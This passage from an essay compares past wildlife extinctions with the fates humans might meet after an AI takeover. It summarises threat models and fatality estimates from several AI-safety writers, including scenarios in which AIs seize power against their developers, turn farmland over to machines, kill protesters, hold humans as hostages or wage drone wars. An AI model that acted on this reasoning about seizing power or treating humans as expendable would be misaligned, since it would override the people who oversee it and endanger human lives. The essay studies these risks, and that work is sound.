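Freitas-Groff also counts invasive mammals, which suddenly bring new abilities to a place without necessarily being more intelligent. Each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. For plant-eating mammals he uses zero, which seems too low, since goats are among the invaders that biologists blame for island extinctions. The estimates are also small because each covers a single introduced species, while cats, rats and pigs can all threaten the birds on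 one island. Risks from AI systems could add up in the same way. When he assumed a separate risk from every AI system, instead of one risk from the technology as a whole, his estimate of extinction risk rose by a factor of ten to a hundred.

### Which animals survived, and how humans compare

Large body size was the main thing the lost species had in common. Only 11 of the 57 land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived, according to Svenning and colleagues, while very few species under ten kilograms died out on the continents. Large animals have continued to do worse. The ecologist William Ripple told Popular Science that 2% of megafauna species have died out in the past 500 years, compared with 0.8% of all vertebrates. Large animals also suffered most in Angola's civil war. Being small doesn't guarantee safety, though. *Bioenergetic trophic trade‐offs determine mass‐dependent extinction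 thresholds across the Cenozoic* (Yeakel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which populations become unstable at both ends of the size range. Humans average about 67 kilograms, which makes them megafauna, but near the lighter end.

Size matters partly because large animals breed slowly, and humans breed even more slowly than their weight suggests. An elephant population can grow by about 7% a year in good conditions, while countries have rarely grown by more than 4% a year from births alone. If something killed people steadily, their numbers would recover more slowly than those of almost any other animal.

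Humans do much better on range and diet, since they live on every continent and eat almost anything. That should help them through a drought or a volcanic winter. But many of the lost animals were also adaptable. Scimitar-toothed cats hunted from Alaska to Texas, and *Notiomastodon*, a South American relative of the elephant, ate grass in some places and leaves in others. Adaptability helps a species survive changes in its surroundings, but it helps much less against an equally adaptable hunter who follows it everywhere.

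Living where people rarely went seems to have helped more. Barnosky cites evidence that the main survivors preferred habitats that kept them away from humans. Some people live in remote mountains, deserts and forests, but most live on good land near water and electricity, where an AI power might want to build.

Human numbers also depend on energy. Barnosky calculates that the total weight of the world's large land mammals, including people and livestock, did not return to its old level until about the start of the Industrial Revolution, and that fossil fuels then pushed it far higher. People can live on many foods, but feeding eight billion of them takes fertiliser, fuel and transport. Most would probably starve without these, although about a billion people lived in 1800 with very little of any of them.

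### Why a share of species is not a probability for one

The loss of half of the large mammals would imply a one in two chance of extinction for humans only if humans were like a large mammal picked at random. Humans also belong to broader groups, and the share lost depends on which group one picks. The same 178 lost species were half of all large mammals but only about 4% of all mammals, of which Barnosky counts 4,629 living species. Among all animals and plants the share would be close to zero, since the event affected only large mammals, as Lister (2011) stresses in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*.

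The species within a group did not face equal odds either. Once skilled hunters had spread through the Americas, a species of giant ground sloth probably had almost no chance of surviving, while a species of rabbit was almost certain to survive, so an average extinction rate is misleading for both. Humans differ from every animal in the record because they can understand what is happening to them, make weapons and bargain. They also build the AI systems, which Freitas-Groff gives as a reason his figures may be too high. He says they may be too low because AI could improve itself and far exceed human intelligence, which would make it more dangerous than a merely cleverer species.

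Ice-age hunters killed mammoths for meat, and an AI power would hardly need to eat people, so the cause of those extinctions may not apply to AI. Freitas-Groff answers that hunting and disease are both examples of one species expanding without regard for its neighbours, and that AI could do this in its own way. That is reasonable for habitat loss but less so for hunting, which probably did most of the damage. Hunters pursue animals, whereas a power that wants land has no reason to chase people who leave it. An AI that used up human bodies for their atoms, as in Yudkowsky's line, would be closer to the ice-age case.

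Finally, Freitas-Groff's extinction figures count a species as surviving even if few of its members remain. The study of genomes estimates that the total number and weight of large animals fell by 92% to 95% over the past 50,000 years. If eight billion people declined by the same proportion, 400 million to 640 million would be left.

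## What an indifferent AI power would do to humans

No AI power exists yet, so nobody can count its victims the way biologists estimate wildlife losses. But the rule of gain, cost and weight doesn't depend on who the inhabitants are. Writers on the human case disagree mainly about the weight, and several think war between AI powers would change the gain and the cost.

### If humans count for nothing

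Soares argued that an indifferent AI could take Earth's energy and material as well as the far larger supply in space. He was answering a common reply to the ant comparison, that an AI power would leave Earth alone because space has so much more. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about sunlight in a 2024 Twitter thread. He imagines AIs enclosing the Sun in a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a hole so that sunlight still reached Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, then had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77, but he won't send it to you because he has no particular wish to, and Yudkowsky's point is that indifferent AIs likewise wouldn't leave the hole.

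An AI that gives no weight to human welfare seems to have no reason to give up even a tiny gain for people's sake, so the small size of the sacrifice doesn't make it likely.

Soares's own example, the energy stored in living things, is less convincing, though his unchecked figure of ten times a day's sunlight is roughly right, at least on land. The world's plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, or about three kilograms per square metre. Burning dry plant matter containing that much carbon releases about 115 megajoules, about seven times the 16 megajoules of sunlight that an average square metre of land receives in a day. The ratio is several times higher in a tropical forest.

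But an AI can burn a forest only once. If a power station turns 35% of the heat into electricity, a square metre of forest yields about 40 megajoules. A solar panel that captures 20% of the sunlight on the same ground yields about 3 megajoules a day, so it produces more than the fire did within two weeks. All the world's plants together hold a little under 30 years of humanity's present energy use, so a young AI power that was short of fuel might want to burn them. A mature one would gain very little by doing so, because the plants hold less energy than the Sun puts out in a ten-thousandth of a second.

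People's bodies would matter even less as a source of material, since they contain about 1/7,500 as much carbon as plants do. An indifferent AI power would have much more use for the land people farm than for their bodies, which makes the case more like ordinary habitat conversion than Yudkowsky's line about atoms suggests.

### Farmland under solar panels

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how everyone could die this way without anybody intending it. In the story, humanoid robots become common from 2027, gain legal rights, and by 2030 have taken over almost all paid work. Robots then make and buy most goods. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that poisons people but not machines builds up in some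 places. Humans protest, but they are a small minority of voters by then, and the machines kill violent protesters "as pests". Most of the remaining humans starve within a few years.

American landowners can already often earn several times as much by leasing a field to a solar company as by renting it to a farmer. Most fields stay in crops because solar companies need little land and billions of people pay for food. In the story, people have lost their wages, so they can't outbid the machines.

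Critch and Tsimerman present this as something that could happen and that people can still prevent, and they give no probability. Their scenario requires that people in most countries lose their income and political power at around the same time, and that no government protects farmland while it still can. Either condition might not be met. If both are, the scenario requires no further malice or accident. It resembles what happened to wildlife in Kenya's rangelands more than a film about killer robots.

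### A billionth of everything

Paul Christiano thinks these arguments spend too little time on how much weight an AI would give to human survival. In his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing humans. The main downside of sparing them is delay. An AI economy growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and growing more carefully would take longer, probably closer to a month than a year. Roughly, an AI power that expected to operate for ten billion years would lose about one part in 120 billion of that time by starting a month late.

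Because the gain is so small, even slight concern for people would be enough to save them, or slight hostility to doom them. Christiano therefore calls the question of whether an AI would care a tiny amount, for or against people, "the crux of the issue".

Yudkowsky's own example gives Christiano a little support. One reader of Yudkowsky's thread pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. None of it reaches you, because you aren't one of his causes, but anyone who predicted that he would give something away would have been right. So it matters whether humans would be among the causes an AI happened to care about. Another reader thought humans had an advantage because they already exist and an AI would have to do something with them. Christiano adds that humans would have created the AI, dealt with it, and looked like an important party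 in the world. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI cares nothing about humans, but not 90%.

Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, which is getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. An AI with some fondness for humans might want to change them, as even keen conservationists might want to remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature. It might hold people for ever to the moral ideas of the 2020s, or grant their wishes without safeguards until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which far outnumber humans.

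These examples show that slight concern could go wrong, but not how often it would. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". If the AI kept an improved copy of humanity, he would still count that as killing everyone, so part of his disagreement with Christiano is about what to call that outcome.

Another worry is that an AI might care about humans a little, but not enough to keep them alive. If a fast-growing economy is taking the Earth apart, air and food are no longer free. A reader of Yudkowsky's thread imagines an AI that would pay a dollar for a person's survival but not the price of a sealed habitat. The energy needed, at least, would not make the habitat expensive. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Growing their food under lamps might take a hundred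 times as much, which is still less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

The way of keeping people alive that uses the fewest resources might not be one they would choose. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, ranks the options by the resources they require. Leaving the Earth habitable probably takes less than a billionth of long-run resources, and keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil takes even less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth. An AI with very slight concern for people could well pick an option that uses few resources, much as conservationists saved the condor with a few zoos while wildlife in general kept declining.

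### Devoted servants who fail

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, reverses the ant comparison. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them and that the humans write short memoirs about it.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters, because ants understand those tasks. They never develop medicine, so when a disease arrives the colonies collapse, and the humans carry on working without much distress. In the second, the ants have made killing anteaters very satisfying for humans, so humans run enormous anteater farms and drop the animals beside the colonies to spear them, usually before they harm the ants. Later humans understand the fungus that causes the disease, but they are only allowed to give the ants information, and ants can't understand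 what a fungus is.

The last two memoirs are more cheerful. In one, humans treat the anthill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, which stay on Earth in anthills that nobody may alter. In the other, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and on its advice humans send some ants off at close to the speed of light.

These humans have far more than slight concern, yet most of them still fail to protect the ants. Conitzer argues that a truly superintelligent AI would have options that people could not have thought of, so they could not tell it in advance what to do about them. This makes Soares and Yudkowsky's list seem less like a collection of oddities.

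The comparison has limits, and Conitzer notes several of them. Ants didn't create humans, and an AI might be better than people at everything without being as far above them as people are above ants. He doubts this more modest picture but thinks many alignment researchers have something like it in mind. Unlike ants, people can also learn what a fungus is, so an AI that wanted to help could explain a good deal to them, though perhaps not everything. An AI that merely tolerates people has a smaller problem, since it only has to leave their air, water and fields alone.

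### Half of humanity, or nearly all

Greenblatt also estimated how many people would die in an AI takeover, which he defines as AIs that work against their developers' intentions seizing effectively all power. He calls his notes on this speculative and low-effort. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die on average, and that humanity would go extinct in about 25% of cases. He bases these figures on three causes.

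| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure given | 5% |

The takeover row applies only if industry hasn't already killed everyone. Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, because killing people may make it easier for weaker AIs to take over or stay in power afterwards. The three chances of extinction add up to about 24%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to roughly half of all people.

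The industrial row depends heavily on slight concern. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 80% likely that a small motive would be enough. He includes outside motives, such as the possibility that aliens might one day reward the AI for keeping humans alive. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 68% chance that people survive the expansion, which he raises a little because some AIs might care a lot and others might not want to expand quickly.

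A reader of the notes accepted this reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. With everything else unchanged, this raises the chance that industry kills a large share of people from 25% to nearly 90%. So the estimate depends mostly on how likely its author thinks slight concern is, and nobody has a good way to measure that. Greenblatt has also revised his own numbers. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later cut it to about 20%.

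Another critic, writing on LessWrong in 2026, thinks the middle of the range is unlikely, where billions die and the rest live on because they are too harmless to bother with. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and an AI power would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids also keep deaths low while they work, but deaths rise suddenly once they fail. The critic compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between.

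This critic estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of an outcome in between. By these estimates, a takeover kills about 89% of people on average. That average seems to imply that none of the outcomes in the first group are takeovers. If so, about one takeover in five kills more than 1% of people but leaves more than a tiny remnant.

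Wildlife populations very often end up depleted but not extinct. The total weight of Gorongosa's large plant-eaters fell by about 96%, but some survived, partly because the last animals are the hardest to find and the least worth hunting. Unlike antelope, humans can organise, and an enemy who expects the survivors to strike back has a reason to keep killing after it would otherwise stop being worth the effort, as wolf hunters did. The critic's argument therefore depends on how dangerous a defeated humanity would be. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, an AI power could win without exterminating humans, though a weak one struggling to win might not have that choice.

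### When AI powers fight each other

The discussion so far has assumed one AI power, or several that get along. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AIs. Redwood Research lists cases in which AIs' slight concern for people fails to save them, including an industrial race among AIs that can't coordinate.

Suppose two AI powers of equal size are both building factories and power stations as fast as they can, and one accepts a month's delay to keep the Earth livable. How far it falls behind depends on how quickly their industries double. In the table, both powers grow at the same rate apart from the delay.

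| Industry doubles every | Size compared with its rival | Share of the two powers' total |
|---|---|---|
| year | 94% | 49% |
| two months | 71% | 41% |
| month | 50% | 33% |
| week | 5% | 5% |

A power with no rivals would lose less than a billionth of its future resources by waiting a month. If it had a rival whose industry doubled every two months, it would lose about a sixth of them, and it might lose everything if the rival, now larger, attacked. An AI willing to give a millionth of its wealth to keep people alive might still decide not to, because it couldn't protect anyone if it lost the war.

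The last row probably overstates the problem, since an industry that doubled every week might also need much less than a month to work around the humans. Christiano thinks that people who expect very fast growth should estimate the delay at hours or days. The first row shows that rivalry hardly matters if growth is slow. If industry doubles every year, waiting a month sets a power back about as much as an ordinary piece of bad luck.

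If both powers wait, neither falls behind. If each could check on the other, they could agree to keep the oceans cool, as governments agree to limit weapons. People have only occasionally made such agreements work for wildlife, and they failed to limit North Sea fishing fleets after the Second World War. AI powers might be better than fishing ministries at making and checking agreements, or they might trust each other too little to try. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that they could also agree with each other and forget about humans. Another noted that colonial powers fought each other constantly and still took over the places they had come to.

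Rivalry can help the weaker party. For much of the eighteenth century the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, kept some of their independence because both Britain and France wanted them as allies, and they lost much of that bargaining power when Britain defeated France. Elephants in Angola could never become allies in this way, but Greenblatt mentions that AIs might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while.

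Being valued by one side can also put humans in danger, as it did the gorillas of Virunga. If one AI power cared about humans and another didn't, the second could hold humans hostage. Christiano expects that weak AIs might make such threats, and carry them out, to get humans themselves to back down.

Combatants also destroy places they don't want for themselves, as in Vietnam. An AI power might wreck ports, power lines and chip factories because its enemy was using them. Humans depend on most of the same things, so they would be harmed on a scale that wild animals rarely are. Wildlife can recover over decades, as in Gorongosa, but the people in a city of ten million can't live that long without electricity and food.

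Humans could also begin as parties to the war. In a second story by Critch and Tsimerman, nations hand their borders over to fleets of drones and write red lines into the software. One violation triggers an automatic reply, which crosses another line. Leaders who want to stop the escalation look weak, and the fighting spreads into a global war. The machines keep fighting as the people in each country die. Human wars tend to wind down when soldiers go hungry or refuse to fight, but this war would have no such limit.

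Soares doubts that long fights over resources are likely, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If so, the race would end early. The winner could then spare humans by giving up only the tiny share of resources that Christiano describes, but an indifferent winner would still take the land.

### What kept people out of the refuges

Wildlife has benefited greatly where people have stayed away, as in the Chernobyl zone and along the Korean border. Such land could shelter humans from AI powers only if whatever kept people out also kept machines out.

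Radiation at the levels found in most of the Chernobyl zone would not stop machines. A dose of about four or five grays, the unit for absorbed radiation, kills around half of the people who receive it in a short time and go untreated. Ordinary computer chips usually survive tens of grays, so a machine that absorbed one gray a year, far more than anyone would accept for a worker, might run for decades. Much stronger radiation does stop machines, but nobody could shelter in it. In 1986, remote-controlled vehicles broke down among pieces of the reactor core on the roof of the Chernobyl plant, and soldiers had to clear the roof with shovels.

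Mines would be a nuisance to an AI power's ground robots, but it would lose only machines to them, and its drones could fly over minefields. The mines in Korea remain largely because clearing them would bring people within range of the enemy, and because an army that wants protection from attack has no reason to remove them. Mines give much weaker protection without an army behind them, and clearance teams have already removed the ones in the Falklands.

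The refuges also had few hunters. An AI power doesn't eat, so it wouldn't hunt humans for food. In that respect humans would be better placed than elephants, since hungry armed men did most of the damage in Africa's wars. But humans would have to grow their own food, whereas a few hundred cranes can live on spilled rice. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland for each person. If every hectare of the Korean strip and the whole Chernobyl zone were good cropland, with fertiliser, they would feed fewer than three million people.

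### Air, water and mild temperatures

People have also limited the harm they do to wildlife because people and wildlife need many of the same things. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly because more ultraviolet light would give people skin cancer and cataracts. Frogs and plankton benefited without anyone having to care about them. Limits on smoke, sewage and radioactive fallout have helped wildlife in the same way.

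Machines may not share these needs, as in Critch and Tsimerman's first story. Greenblatt takes the boiling of the oceans seriously, since a large enough industry would give off that much heat. But chips fail when they get too hot, and data centres now use a lot of fresh water for cooling, so an AI power in its first years would have some reason to keep the climate roughly as it is. It might get round these limits by moving its hottest industry into space or building machines that tolerate heat, whereas humans can't redesign themselves as easily.

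The biggest difference between the wildlife record and the future these writers fear is probably that an indifferent AI power could change the atmosphere everywhere. Elk are abundant in the Chernobyl zone partly because the rest of the world still has breathable air and rain. If the atmosphere changed, no reserve boundary would help, and the only refuge would be a sealed one that somebody maintained.

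### Refugees who could build a rival

An AI power might well worry that humans in a refuge would build it a rival, a risk that the deer in the Korean strip don't pose to people. Soares argues that killing the humans would be easier than monitoring them everywhere as they tried to hide their activities. A commenter on his essay replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. Soares didn't answer this point directly.

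The commenter is probably right about a rich AI power at peace. It would have enough resources to guard humans, but it would still need a reason to use them that way instead of on something it preferred. Slight concern for humans would be enough, as would a treaty or a belief that humans might prove useful. If it gave humans no weight, it would compare the resources needed to keep guarding them with those needed to kill them once.

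Animals do well in the Korean Demilitarized Zone because the armies there ignore them. A refuge for humans would instead have guards, searches and probably a ban on computers. It would be more like a gorilla reserve, where wardens decide what goes on inside. Its people would have little say over their own future, even if they lived long and comfortable lives.

### Ground that neither side can hold

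One kind of refuge that might still work is land that neither of two opposing AI powers dares to enter, like the land between the two Korean armies. Machines could keep up such a standoff as well as people can, because it doesn't depend on the weakness of human bodies.

Such ground could be much wider than four kilometres. In Ukraine, drones have made a strip many kilometres deep along the front too dangerous for most vehicles, and longer-ranged weapons would presumably widen it. But those drones target people. A sensor can tell a deer from a soldier, but a farmer's vehicle, radio or shed could be mistaken for the enemy's. The Korean strip shelters musk deer while keeping humans out, and a strip between AI powers might do the same. It would be a refuge for people only if both powers agreed to let them live there, as the two Koreas let a few villagers live inside the DMZ.

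People's safety would then depend on the standoff lasting, much as the safety of the North Sea's fish depended on the war. Two AI powers that made peace, or one that won, would reconsider what the land in the strip was worth.
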